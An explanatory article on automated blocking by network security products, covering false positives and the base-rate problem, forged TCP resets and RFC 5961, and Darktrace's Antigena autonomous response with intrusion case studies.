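# Autonomous network response and automated blocking by security products

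## What automated response is, and why a wrong block is costly

Automated response is any action a security product takes against suspected malicious activity beyond raising an alert. The product may cut a connection, limit what a machine can reach or disable a user's account. Its owner can configure it to do so before anyone has looked at the evidence. Products with automated response include firewalls, software agents on laptops and servers, systems that manage user accounts, and network detection and response (NDR) products, which find intrusions by analysing network traffic.

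Suppose that at 3 a.m. a company's file server connects to an internet address it has never contacted before and starts sending data. An intruder may be copying the company's files, or a monthly maintenance job may have just started. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar source of false alarms, a large monthly file transfer that never took place while the product was learning what was normal. A security product that detects the connection can block it at once, propose a block and wait for somebody to approve it, or send an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts and handles its incidents. If the transfer is theft, an alert that someone reads at eight comes five hours late, but a block would break a maintenance job, and the company may not find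 out until it needs the files.

### Detecting and acting

Detection is a judgement about what some activity means, and response is a change to the network, a machine or an account based on that judgement. The same product often does both. NIST distinguishes intrusion prevention systems from intrusion detection systems only by their ability to try to stop what they detect, and adds that administrators can usually turn that ability off.

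How a network product can respond also depends on where it sits. An out-of-band sensor receives only a copy of the traffic, typically from a cable tap or a switch port that mirrors everything passing through the switch, while the original packets continue to their destination. To stop traffic, the sensor must either forge reset packets, which tell both ends to close the connection but often arrive too late, or instruct a firewall, router or switch to do the blocking. An inline device sits in the path of the traffic and can drop packets itself. NIST advised organisations to deploy sensors inline if they meant to use prevention and out-of-band if they did not.

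Problems with an inline device can disrupt the network. An overloaded inline device delays or drops legitimate traffic, whereas an overloaded out-of-band sensor misses some attacks. Phifer (2011), in *Network Intrusion Prevention Buyer's Guide*, told buyers to ask whether a device "fails open", meaning it lets all traffic through when it breaks down.

### From one connection to a whole account

The narrowest common action ends one connection. The program at the other end gets an error, and many programs try again, so a mistake may cause a delay of a few seconds or force a half-finished transfer to start over. The product leaves no rule in place, so nobody needs to undo anything. But if the retry triggers the same detection, the product cuts that connection too, and the task never completes.

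An automated response can block a port, the number that identifies a service on a machine, such as web pages or file sharing. NIST's *Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2001 guide replaced in 2007, lists blocking ports, protocols and services at routers and firewalls among the standard active responses. A wrong block stops the service for everyone whose traffic crosses that firewall, including people who had no part in the suspicious event. An administrator can undo it by deleting the rule, but someone must first work out that a rule caused the problem.

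A product can also block all *unusual* traffic from a device and let the rest through. Heinemeyer (2022), in *What is Autonomous Response and how does it work across the enterprise?*, argued that most automated tools can only quarantine a device completely or do nothing, and so block either too much or too little. He was a director at Darktrace and was arguing for its products, which restrict a device to its learned behaviour. The distinction is still useful. When a product blocks unusual traffic by mistake, routine work continues, but legitimate new activity is stopped, such as the first backup to a new provider, traffic from a freshly installed program, or an engineer's emergency repair. The restriction stays in place until staff lift it or, if it has a time limit, until it expires.

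Isolation, or quarantine, cuts a device off from all or nearly all of the network, for instance by moving it to a separate virtual segment. Isolating a laptop stops one person's work, while isolating a database server stops every application that relies on it. If an agent on the device still has a channel to its management server, staff can release the device from a console. Otherwise someone has to reconfigure the switch or walk to the machine, and then restart the jobs that failed in the meantime.

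Disabling a user account cuts the person off from mail, files and applications on every device they use. Some accounts are used by programs, and disabling one makes scheduled jobs fail, perhaps for days before anyone notices. An administrator can re-enable an account in minutes, although the user may also have to set a new password and sign in again on every device.

NIST also mentions devices that take gentler measures. Some cap the share of bandwidth a protocol may use, and others remove an infected attachment from an email and deliver the rest.

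This order from narrow to broad is only a rough guide to the damage a mistake does, because the damage depends on who relies on the service or machine that stops working. Closing one port on the firewall in front of a hospital's records system interrupts far more than isolating a receptionist's computer. Motzek et al. (2017) describe a way of assessing response plans that starts from these dependencies, because a measure can be highly effective against an attack and still keep an organisation from doing its work.

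### How much the product does without a person

Each of these actions can be automated to a different degree. At the lowest level, the product only recommends an action, such as isolating a machine, and a person carries it out. In human-confirmation mode, the product prepares the action and executes it when someone approves. Engineers who study automation call this management by consent. In what they call management by exception, the system announces an action and carries it out unless somebody objects in time. In autonomous mode, the product acts without asking anyone, and staff can only reverse the action afterwards.

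In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) divide autonomy into five levels, from manual to fully autonomous. They criticise earlier schemes for treating autonomy as fixed or as an on-off setting, although SOC tasks differ widely in complexity and risk. Commercial products have long allowed some of this variation. By 2007, according to NIST, most network sensors let administrators choose which preventive action, if any, to use for each type of alert. A company can therefore let a device cut suspicious connections automatically but require approval before it quarantines a server.

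The effect of these settings depends on staffing. If nobody is on shift at 3 a.m., a product that needs approval will take no action until morning, while one that lets staff veto its actions will, in practice, act alone.

### False positives and the base rate

A false positive is legitimate activity that a product judges malicious. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate events that the product wrongly flags. Precision is the share of a product's positive verdicts, or of its actions, that are correct. A product can have a very low false positive rate and still have very poor precision.

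Take a network with one million connections in a day, ten of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. On average it catches 9.9 of the ten attacks. It also flags 0.1% of 999,990 legitimate connections, which comes to about 1,000. Its precision is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.98%

So about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all connections correctly.

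The cause is the rarity of attacks. Write *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(I|A) = P(I) · P(A|I) / [P(I) · P(A|I) + P(not I) · P(A|not I)]

Here P(I), the base rate, is 1 in 100,000, while P(not I) is almost 1. The false positive rate, P(A|not I), therefore carries nearly its full weight in the denominator, and the detection rate, P(A|I), counts for almost nothing. A detector that caught all ten attacks would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate does far more, as the same example shows with detection held at 99%:

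| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | about 1 | 91% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic treatment of this problem. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. In Axelsson's medical example, a patient tests positive for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Although the test is 99% accurate, the patient's chance of being ill is about 1%.

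Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector missed nothing, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be genuine. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% would be genuine. He also looked at research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He presented his inputs as assumptions, but he saw no reason for the problem to fade, since faster computers would produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

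A buyer also cannot look up the false positive rate a detection system will have on their own network. The same system may have a different rate on each network, according to a NIST bulletin (2003).

When a product only raises alerts, a person can catch a false positive before it does damage. A thousand false alerts still use up analysts' time and attention, and Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. But the 3 a.m. maintenance job finishes. If the product turns the same thousand verdicts into blocks, it stops other people's work before anyone can filter out the mistakes. TechTarget's *The basics of network intrusion prevention systems* therefore advises special care with tuning when prevention is turned on.

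The usual way of tuning a detector makes this worse. Reducing missed attacks generally increases false positives, and NIST observed that many organisations accept that trade-off, even though it gives analysts more alarms to sort. The trade-off looks much less attractive when no analyst reviews an alarm before the product blocks. At a precision of 1%, blocking on every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping one attack justifies about a hundred wrongful interruptions. That may well be true for single web connections, but it rarely will be for servers.

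If a product doesn't respond to a real intrusion, the intruder carries on. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) starts from the dilemma that responding to every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting before responding. Another option is to require stronger evidence for a block than for an alert, so that a product that raises a thousand alarms in a day acts on only a handful of them.

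### From detection to prevention

Research on automated intrusion detection began around 1980 and grew in the 1990s, when commercial network products also appeared. Most of these products monitored activity and reported what they found. NIST wrote in 2001 that many commercial systems relied solely on passive responses, which leave any further action to people. Products with active responses sent TCP resets or reconfigured routers and firewalls. *Enhancing Response in Intrusion Detection Systems* described the same pattern and added that a person typically had to start any active responses a product offered.

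In the early 2000s vendors moved the detector into the path of the traffic and sold it as intrusion prevention. Wickham (2003), in *Intrusion Detection Is Dead. Long Live Intrusion Prevention!*, expected the new systems to make plain detection obsolete soon. A month later Richard Stiennon, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called intrusion detection systems "a market failure" and said that prevention systems had stalled too. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner Intrusion Detection Systems a Bust* (2003), the firm listed false positives and negatives among the main problems and predicted that detection systems would be obsolete by 2005. It advised buyers to spend their money on good firewalls, which it expected to take over the blocking. Angry vendors complained that Gartner had ignored several key facts, eWeek's *IDS: What Lies Ahead?* reported.

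Gartner was partly right. Firewalls with built-in prevention began to displace separate prevention devices, although Phifer put sales of separate devices at $939 million in 2010, up 5% from the year before. Detection without blocking also continued after 2005, in part because customers ran their new prevention devices that way. Phifer cited a Gartner estimate that 25% of enterprise prevention devices started out in an "IDS-only mode", with blocking turned off. Administrators watched what the device detected, adjusted its policies and enabled blocking over time, though fear of downtime limited how much they enabled. The estimate covers only the start of a deployment, and it implies that most devices started with at least some blocking enabled.

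In a 2007 guide, NIST recommended starting with a few sensors and with their prevention capabilities disabled. It drafted a revision in 2012 but never finalized it and has since retired the draft. Some sensors described in the guide have a simulation mode, which suppresses every preventive action and records when the sensor would have taken one. A customer can use that record to count how many blocks would have been wrong on its own network, since a vendor's test can't measure the local false positive rate. The count covers only what happened during the trial, so a two-week simulation can easily miss a maintenance job that runs once a month.

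## Cutting connections with forged resets

An out-of-band sensor can stop a connection only indirectly. Weaver, Sommer and Paxson (2009), in *Detecting Forged TCP Reset Packets*, listed four ways to do so. The sensor can instruct a router to block the traffic, inject bogus data that puts the two ends out of sync, forge a FIN (the packet with which a machine normally ends a connection), or forge a TCP reset. Bogus data can trigger storms of packets between the two machines, and a machine that receives a FIN may keep sending. A reset ends the connection at once, and only one end has to accept it.

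US military security guidance once backed the use of forged resets. One check, reproduced on the site STIG Viewer (2013), required administrators to identify the rule that sent them at the network perimeter when malware or unexpected traffic appeared.

### How the sensor forges a reset

TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, carries email, file transfers and much of the web. It numbers every byte each side sends. A packet's sequence number gives the position of its first byte, and its acknowledgement number gives the next byte its sender expects from the other side. Each machine also announces a receive window, which is how many more bytes it is ready to accept.

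Suppose a laptop is uploading a file to an outside server and the sensor's software decides to stop it.

1. The sensor reads the laptop's latest packet. The sequence number is 500,000 and the packet carries 1,460 bytes, so the server will next expect byte 501,460. The acknowledgement number is 20,000, so the laptop will next expect byte 20,000 from the server.
2. The sensor builds a reset for the server, with the laptop's address as the source and 501,460 as the sequence number.
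3. It builds another for the laptop, with the server's address as the source and 20,000 as the sequence number.
4. It sends both. A machine that accepts a reset closes the connection and neither sends nor accepts anything more on it.

The laptop keeps sending while this happens. If three more full packets reach the server before the forged reset does, the server expects byte 505,840 and ignores a reset numbered 501,460. Resets from a slow or overloaded sensor arrive too late more often. Distance matters too, because the laptop keeps transmitting until a reset reaches it.

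The reset addressed to the laptop is more likely to work. During an upload the server sends little except acknowledgements, which contain no new bytes, so the laptop still expects byte 20,000. After the laptop closes the connection, it answers any later packet from the server with a genuine reset, which carries the correct number and closes the server's end too. When both sides are sending data, both forged resets can be out of date when they arrive.

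Many sensors therefore send several resets with increasing sequence numbers. Snort, a widely used open-source intrusion prevention system, allows up to 20 attempts, and its *README.active* file calls the technique "strafing". Weaver and colleagues could identify some products by the sequence numbers in their resets. Comcast, a US internet provider, used equipment from the company Sandvine to interrupt its customers' file sharing, and the second reset in each pair was numbered 12,503 higher than the first. Sandvine's chief technology officer told Weaver and colleagues that this was a bug and that the intended step was far smaller.

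The same study found some evidence that resets can work quickly. An Israeli provider, Bezeq International, interrupted 30 file-sharing connections with the researchers' institute, and only two exchanged more than a few hundred bytes. But those connections used ordinary file-sharing software in 2008, and an intruder has more reason to prepare for interruptions.

### What RFC 5961 changed

The original TCP standard told a machine to accept any reset whose sequence number fell inside its receive window. This made allowance for lost packets, but it also helped attackers who couldn't see the traffic and had to guess. Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal (2010), in *Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks*, the internet standards document numbered RFC 5961, worked out how many guesses such an attacker needed. If the attacker already knows the addresses and ports, and the window is *W* bytes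 wide, the average is

2³¹ / W

A window of 32,768 bytes gives 65,536 packets, which an ordinary internet connection in 2010 could send without difficulty. RFC 5961 recommended stricter handling:

- If the reset carries exactly the next expected sequence number, the machine closes the connection.
- If the number is inside the window but not exact, the machine keeps the connection open and sends a "challenge ACK", an acknowledgement that states the number it expects.
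- If the number is outside the window, the machine discards the reset silently.

A blind attacker now needs about 2.1 billion guesses on average. Genuine resets still work, because a machine that has closed the connection answers the challenge with a second reset, using the exact sequence number from the challenge. When a sensor has forged the reset, the challenge goes to a machine whose connection is still open. That machine treats it as a duplicate acknowledgement, and the transfer continues.

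The change took away a security sensor's margin for error, although it was not aimed at sensors, which can read the current numbers. Ramaiah and colleagues state that it gives no protection against somebody on the path of the traffic. Under the old rule, a reset numbered some way ahead of the stream closed the connection if it landed within a window of perhaps 65,535 bytes, but now it only draws a challenge. A sensor that sees the challenge could copy the number into a fresh reset, but new data may arrive first and make that number out of date. The stricter check is also common in practice, since Dumazet, an engineer at Google, added it to Linux.

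### How much data passes first

Suppose the upload fills a link of 1 gigabit per second, and one millisecond passes between the suspicious packet and the moment a reset takes effect. The amount of data that gets through is

1,000,000,000 bits per second ÷ 8 × 0.001 seconds = 125,000 bytes

or about 83 packets of 1,500 bytes. This is an upper limit, since most connections use only part of a link. The calculation also shows how little strafing helps when data is flowing at full speed. Twenty resets spaced one full packet apart cover 29,200 bytes, which the link carries in about a quarter of a millisecond.

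How much 125,000 bytes matter depends on what the intruder wants. A one-gigabyte archive takes eight seconds to send at this speed, so a reset after a millisecond saves nearly all of it. A list of passwords may already be gone by then. An exploit that fits in one packet reaches its target at about the time the sensor receives its copy. *Stopping Threats in Their Tracks*, the security vendor Stellar Cyber's announcement of its reset feature, promises to halt a theft "before any data leaves the perimeter". An out-of-band sensor can't do that if it detects the theft by seeing the data leave.

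Many kinds of detection also take longer than one millisecond. A sensor can match a known exploit in a single packet. But it may need minutes of traffic to recognise that a machine is contacting an outside server at suspiciously regular intervals, in which case the reset's transit time hardly matters.

### What resets cannot stop

Resets exist only in TCP. They have no effect on UDP, which sends packets without first setting up a connection, so they cannot stop most DNS lookups or QUIC, the protocol beneath the newest version of HTTP. IBM's *About the block response* says that its intrusion prevention appliance can block only TCP connections when it monitors passively. A product can get around this limit by having other equipment do the blocking. Darktrace, for example, advertises an integration with Cisco firewalls as a way to reach more of the network, "including UDP connections".

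A forged reset also looks like an attack to other network equipment. Many routers and switches can check that a packet arrives from the direction of its source address. Vectra AI's *TCP reset does not stop modern attacks* explains that this filter, in its strict mode, drops the reset because the sensor usually sits somewhere else. The customer then has to weaken this protection or do without the resets. ExtraHop's *TCP Resets (RST)* (2021) adds that switches may discard resets as part of a suspected flood, and that a reset may close the wrong connection if the traffic passes through a proxy server. Address translation between the sensor and either end also causes problems, because the connection has different addresses on each side of the translator.

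Programs can also reconnect immediately after a reset, so some products keep sending resets. Stellar Cyber's setup page *ATH Example* configures a response that runs for 180 seconds and cuts every TCP connection to or from the suspected machine unless the administrator limits it to one port. For TCP traffic, this amounts to three minutes of isolation. Stellar Cyber advertises resets as a way to stop suspicious sessions "without isolating an entire host", but that is true only if the customer narrows the default.

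The most common kinds of encryption, TLS and SSH, don't prevent forged resets, because they encrypt the data that TCP carries but leave the TCP header readable. *Off-Path TCP Exploits* (2025) describes experiments in which forged resets closed encrypted SSH sessions. According to RFC 5961, only IPsec, which works beneath TCP, protects a connection fully. Vectra AI's claim that encryption prevents the injection of forged resets is therefore too broad, but it holds for tunnels. If a virtual private network wraps many connections in one, the sensor sees only the outer one and can't pick out a single connection inside it.

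Finally, Cisco's *Active Response Keywords* warns that resets can't replace a firewall because an attacker may ignore them. This matters most when the attacker controls both ends of the connection, as when a compromised laptop reports to the attacker's own server. A company server that the attacker is still trying to break into will normally accept the reset, which ends the connection.

### Resets compared with other ways of blocking

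An inline device withholds the packet that triggered the detection and everything after it, so it doesn't have to act before the connection's next packets arrive. Many inline devices still send resets so that the two ends close promptly instead of retransmitting until they give up. Snort puts the reset into the stream in place of the offending packet, so one attempt is enough. Cisco supports resets only in inline deployments and describes them as unsuitable for passive ones. UDP has no reset, but according to Cisco's *Active Responses in Intrusion Drop Rules*, the device can close a UDP session by other means.

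With a firewall block list, one product detects the threat and the firewall does the blocking. Vectra's product, for instance, publishes the address of a compromised machine in a text file, and the customer's firewalls fetch the file at intervals and block the addresses in it. A block takes effect only when the firewall next reads the list, and it lasts until somebody removes the entry or the entry expires. It doesn't stop traffic between two machines on the same side of the firewall. Host isolation does, but it needs either an agent on the machine or control of the switch port.

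| Method | What gets through first | What it can block | How long it lasts | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reset | Everything until one end accepts the reset | TCP connections the sensor can see | One connection, unless the sensor keeps sending resets | A failed task, or repeated failures if the program retries |
| Inline drop | Nothing from the offending packet onward | Any protocol that crosses the device | As long as the device applies the rule | The service stops for everyone whose traffic matches the rule |
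| Firewall block list | Everything until the firewall loads the new entry | Any protocol that crosses the firewall | Until the entry expires or staff delete it | A machine loses contact with everything beyond the firewall |
| Host isolation | Everything until the agent or switch acts | All or nearly all of the machine's traffic | Until staff release the machine | Its users, and every system that depends on it, stop working |

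ExtraHop ranks resets as the easiest method to set up and the least effective, followed by router rules, firewalls and inline prevention systems. The ranking suits ExtraHop's business, since the company promotes integrations with firewalls and endpoint agents, but the way resets work supports it. Resets do have an advantage over the stronger methods, because an organisation can add them without putting new equipment in the traffic's path, installing anything on its machines or changing its firewall.

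### Two outages, told by a competitor

Breaking a single connection usually does little harm, but breaking one between routers can disrupt other traffic. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. Two neighbouring routers do this over one TCP session that may stay open for months. If the session closes, each router discards the routes it learned from the other, and traffic that depended on those routes must take another path or stop. The routers then reconnect and rebuild their tables. Because of this disruption, Ramaiah and colleagues named BGP as the application that forged resets could potentially hurt most.

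Vectra AI describes two outages that it attributes to resets. In one, a Vectra competitor's product flagged active sessions inside a data centre as malicious and reset them. The core network needed those sessions, so the data centre went down. In the other, resets corrupted a company's self-service purchasing application, and for several days customers had to buy services through human operators.

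Both accounts are anonymous. Vectra gives no dates, products or technical records, and it introduces the commerce case as an anecdote it had heard. It also sells alternatives to resets, which it doesn't offer. Its marketing article *TCP Reset Does Not Stop Modern Attacks* (Bilen, 2025) uses the same criticisms to promote its tools for locking down machines, accounts and traffic.

The data-centre story is still plausible. Large data centres often run BGP internally, and a sensor that resets a session between two core routers could do this kind of damage. Vectra tells the story right after a warning about BGP, but never says which protocol the lost sessions used. Routers can sign their TCP packets with a shared key, and a sensor without the key can't forge a valid reset. If these were BGP sessions, the operators had probably not turned signing on.

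The commerce story is harder to judge. A well-designed database discards an unfinished transaction when its connection breaks, so an application whose data a reset could corrupt was probably at risk from any network fault. The security product may have exposed the weakness by breaking many connections in a short time, but outsiders can't confirm that without a post-mortem.

Lumu, another vendor that doesn't offer resets, calls the commerce outage a "documented" case in *The Limitations of TCP Reset (RST) as a Response Mechanism* and says that more than one entire data centre went down. Lumu cites no source, and its details match Vectra's too closely to count as independent confirmation.

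Vendors that offer resets defend them as useful where the alternatives are unavailable or too drastic. Stellar Cyber says its feature needs no extra hardware and cuts a session without interrupting the rest of the business. It quotes Airton Coelho, chief technology officer of Future Technologies, who said his company saw resets immediately interrupt attempts to steal data in environments without endpoint agents, such as industrial control systems. That is a good argument for resets, because many factory controllers can't run a security agent and a sensor may be the only thing that can intervene. But the testimonial doesn't include the number of attacks stopped or legitimate sessions cut. Stellar Cyber recommends resets for detections with strong evidence, such as a match with a known exploit or a confirmed connection to an attacker's server. Its setup instructions warn about filters and address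 translation, but not about routing sessions.

### What customers have reported

First-hand accounts of these products cutting legitimate traffic are scarce, and most are short forum posts. In the best-observed case, from April 2008, Weaver and colleagues noticed a mail server at the University of Victoria in Canada repeatedly trying to deliver one message to their institute, a delivery-failure notice provoked by a mail virus. Ten resets interrupted each attempt partway through, and over five days the server never delivered the message. The researchers suspected that a virus scanner on the network had mistaken the notice for the virus itself, but the site's administrators had not replied to them by publication, so the cause remains a guess. The case does show that retrying fails when the sensor makes the same decision every time.

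Other reports involve inline products, and the people reporting the problem could at least see which rule was responsible. In the thread *IPS Signature Update today caused DNS/Server issues* on a WatchGuard customer forum, an administrator describes a firewall that received new detection rules around noon. Most of the company's laptops immediately lost the ability to print or reach servers. The administrator found the rule in the traffic log and added an exception, and everything worked again. Another participant pointed to a WatchGuard notice that acknowledged a false positive.

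Team-IT (2024), a customer of the firewall maker Fortinet, reported that a detection rule had blocked nearly all of its legitimate traffic and blamed Fortinet's rule database. Another user replied that the rule was unlikely to be at fault unless an update had ended the problem. No one in the public thread established the cause.

Mistakes that affect many customers at once are better documented. iTnews' *Meraki firewalls blocked Office365 traffic as attempted intrusion* reports one such case, and Palo Alto Networks' *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026) describes another, caused by a faulty rule. Local mistakes rarely get as much attention, though vendors expect some. Cisco, for example, tells its customers that some legitimate applications are incompatible with intrusion prevention rules.

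Detailed post-mortems of such mistaken blocks from hospitals, universities or public bodies are very hard to find. Some institutions publish outage reports. George Mason University's *Firewall Failure*, for example, explains how one firewall crashed and a backup took over, but that was an equipment failure, not a mistaken block.

One reason for the gap is that people often don't know a security product was involved. A forged reset carries the address of the machine at the other end, so that machine appears to have closed the connection. mpalinka (2022), an administrator, asked on a forum for the traffic analyser Wireshark about unexplained resets that appeared to come from a Linux server. At least six days later, helped by a short label in the packets, they traced the resets to Darktrace Antigena, an automated response product. The administrator didn't say in the post whether the traffic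 was legitimate. Without a label like that one, a forged reset is easy to miss among the real ones. Weaver and colleagues cite a year of traffic at the University of Calgary in which roughly 15% of TCP connections ended in a reset after data had flowed. They also mention researchers who accused an internet provider of forging resets, then withdrew the claim because their own address-translation equipment had caused the resets.

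Organisations that find the cause have little reason to publish it. A short internal outage seldom has to be reported externally, and intruders could learn from a detailed account which product the organisation runs and what triggers it. The administrator usually just adds an exception. Forums attract people with problems, so their threads can't be used to estimate how often these products block correctly. Neither the number of complaints nor the shortage of post-mortems gives a usable error rate. To calculate one, an organisation would have to log every reset and block and then check which connections had been legitimate.

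## Darktrace Antigena and RESPOND: enforcing a device's normal behaviour

The British company Darktrace began selling Antigena in April 2017, when it already sold a system that detected unusual activity. *Darktrace Detection Strategy*, a guide by the outside security firm Expel, describes Antigena as a paid extension that could act on those detections. At launch, Darktrace (2017) said Antigena could slow or stop a compromised connection or device but "does not impact normal business operations". The company later sold the feature as RESPOND and now calls it Autonomous Response, although its alerts still used the name Antigena in 2025. Version 7.2, which Darktrace described in October 2026, also blocks connections inside Kubernetes, a system for running software in short-lived containers.

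### From an unusual connection to a response

The product relies on a learned model of a device's or user's normal behaviour, which Darktrace calls a "pattern of life". Software reads a copy of the network's traffic and records facts about each connection, such as its port and protocol. Darktrace says the software uses these facts to calculate further measures, including how unusual the connection is for that device and whether it looks like a network scan or a program checking in with an outside server.

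A learned model of normal behaviour can catch connections that a fixed rule misses. In a 2017 case described by Darktrace, a company had set its firewall to block outgoing remote-desktop connections, but the rule checked only the port number. A device got past it by using port 30005 to reach an outside server. Darktrace flagged the connection because it had not seen any other device on the network contact that server.

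Darktrace feeds its measurements into named tests, which it also calls models, so an unusual measurement doesn't trigger a response by itself. Fortinet's *Darktrace v1.4.0*, a guide to controlling Darktrace from Fortinet's automation software, lists a model's fields, which include a target score and a set of components. Each component has a metric, a threshold and a time interval, and can carry a weight. Customers can add their own models. So the software learns what is normal for a device, but people set the limits on deviation when they write the tests.

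If a file server contacts an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m. and starts sending data, a detection model might raise an alert based on both the rarity of the address and the volume of data. A separate response model then selects an action. Darktrace's response models have names such as "Antigena Suspicious File Block" and "Antigena Alerts Over Time Block", which suggests that some react to a single event and others to a series of alerts. According to Darktrace, the response stage considers the event, its context and any restrictions the customer has set, then takes the least aggressive action that will contain the threat. The company's product page gives no formula for weighing these factors.

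For the file server, the mildest useful action is probably to block connections to the new address for an hour. Every action has a start time and an expiry time, and staff can end it early or extend it. According to Fortinet, an extension request must give the old duration plus the extra time, in seconds. To add 24 hours to a 30-minute action, the request must give 1,800 + 86,400 = 88,200 seconds.

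The time limit ends a mistaken block even if nobody notices it, but it can also end a correct block before anyone has dealt with the intruder. Default limits can be much longer than an hour. A quarantine that staff start through the workflow in Cisco's *Darktrace /NETWORK* lasts two days unless they change the setting. A companion workflow from Cisco releases the device by cancelling all its active and pending quarantine actions, so an earlier one can't keep it offline.

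### What each action does

Darktrace offers the following actions on the network:

| Action | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Block matching connections | The suspicious connection and later ones like it, such as all outgoing connections to one port | The device's other traffic |
| Enforce the device's pattern of life | Anything the device does not normally do | Its usual connections |
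| Enforce the group pattern of life | Anything unusual for the device's peer group | Whatever its peers normally do, even if it is new for this device |
| Block all outgoing traffic | Connections the device opens | Connections that other machines open to it |
| Block all incoming traffic | Connections that other machines open to the device | Connections the device opens |
| Quarantine | All or nearly all traffic | Almost nothing |

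Customers can also choose an "automatic" setting, in which the software chooses an action based on the details of the alert. For example, if a device behaves suspiciously towards a shared folder on port 445, the product may block only the device's connections to that port.

Blocking matching connections is the narrowest action, and an intruder can get around it by changing servers or tools. *How Darktrace Antigena Thwarted Cobalt Strike Attack* (Evans, 2022) describes intruders who did both. In January 2022 they broke into a customer's unpatched server and installed Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling compromised machines. When Antigena responded to the malware's first attempts to reach its control server, the intruders switched to a different server. They scanned the internal network and tried to write a malicious file to the domain controller, the machine that manages the company's accounts.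 After Antigena intervened again, they tried a remote-administration program, which it also blocked. They paused for about 12 hours, then made a last attempt to reach another internal machine.

Evans wrote that Antigena delayed the attack and that the customer's security team then cleaned the compromised machines. The intruders do not appear to have encrypted anything. The blocks gave the team time to act, but without the team the intruders could have kept trying.

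When the product enforces a device's pattern of life, it allows familiar connections and blocks the rest, including those to an intruder's next server. This avoids much of the need to identify and block each new server separately. Enforcing the group's pattern of life is less strict, so an accountant's laptop that has never opened the payroll site can still do so if other accountants' laptops regularly use it. Darktrace identifies the peer group automatically and chooses between the two versions according to how severe the threat seems.

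A device can also be subject to several actions at once, and the broadest one then determines what its user can do. In a case involving the Hola VPN service, Darktrace listed three actions its product would have taken if it hadn't needed approval: blocking the suspicious addresses and ports, stopping all outgoing connections, and enforcing the pattern of life so that normal activity could continue. But an office computer can do very little of its normal work without outgoing connections.

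On its own, the network product relies on forged resets to block connections, so it has their limits. PeerSpot's *Darktrace* (2026), a collection of user reviews, quotes a security analyst at a healthcare company with more than 10,000 employees who said this made autonomous response unusable in a shared data centre. The company didn't have its own switches there, and the resets had to go through a core switch.

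Darktrace can send the order to other equipment instead. A firewall can block an address, and endpoint agents from Microsoft or CrowdStrike can isolate the machine they run on. Darktrace also sells its own agent, for which the company's *Antigena Endpoint* lists the same timed blocks and pattern-of-life enforcement. An agent works on the device itself, so it doesn't need resets.

### Escalation and limits

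If suspicious activity continues, the product can take stronger action. A cybersecurity administrator at Tharisa told PeerSpot that when more than 2.5 gigabytes leave within a few minutes, the product blocks for an hour, extends the block if the transfer continues, and eventually isolates the device completely.

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes a ransomware attack in which Antigena could only propose actions and nobody intervened in time. A device downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the network had ever contacted. Antigena proposed blocking connections to the server's address and port. When the device contacted the server again, Antigena proposed blocking all the device's outgoing traffic.

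The device was then inactive for four days. When it resumed, it used a remote-administration tool to write files to 38 other machines and compromised 28 of them. Antigena restarted at a lower level of response than it had reached earlier. It proposed enforcing the pattern of life at 08:03 and didn't propose the harsher block on all outgoing traffic until 08:43. At least 40 devices later took part in encrypting files, and Heinemeyer says Antigena would have quarantined them.

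Since none of these actions ran, the case can't show whether the milder one at 08:03 would have stopped the spread. If it had failed, the intruder would have had another 40 minutes before the next action. Starting with a milder action protects legitimate work, but it gives the intruder more time if that action is too weak.

Customers can limit autonomous mode by time, device and event. A company with no night shift might let the product act alone from evening until morning. It might exempt a database server or a factory controller, or allow automatic blocks when a device starts encrypting shared files but only alerts when someone uploads data to a new cloud service. These limits prevent some disruption but reduce protection, and the servers a company is most likely to exempt are often the ones an intruder most wants to reach.

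### The Auto-Color intrusion

Auto-Color is malware that gives an intruder remote control of a Linux machine. *Auto-Color Backdoor* (Rayner and Finn, 2025) describes how it reached a US chemicals company through a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, software that runs business applications. The flaw let outsiders upload files to the server and potentially take it over. SAP disclosed it on 24 April 2025, and by the next day somebody appeared to be probing the company's server for it.

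Early on 27 April an intruder exploited the flaw, and a ZIP file reached the server. The server immediately looked up an address belonging to a security-testing service. Intruders use such services to check whether an exploit has worked, or to smuggle data out inside DNS lookups. Darktrace's product automatically enforced the server's pattern of life for 30 minutes.

The attack continued with more requests to the vulnerable part of the server, and seven files were eventually in place. One of them let the intruder run commands by sending ordinary web requests. About ten hours later, the intruder used it to make the server fetch a script from a cloud storage address. The server then contacted a machine associated with Supershell, a tool for controlling compromised computers, and downloaded Auto-Color about 24 hours after the first exploit.

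That download raised an alert on 28 April at Darktrace's SOC, which monitored the customer's alerts under a subscription. The analysts there extended all the earlier automated actions by another 24 hours. Over six hours, the malware repeatedly tried to reach its control server, and the product blocked the connections. Auto-Color suppresses most of its malicious behaviour when it can't reach that server, so the intruder apparently never got full use of it.

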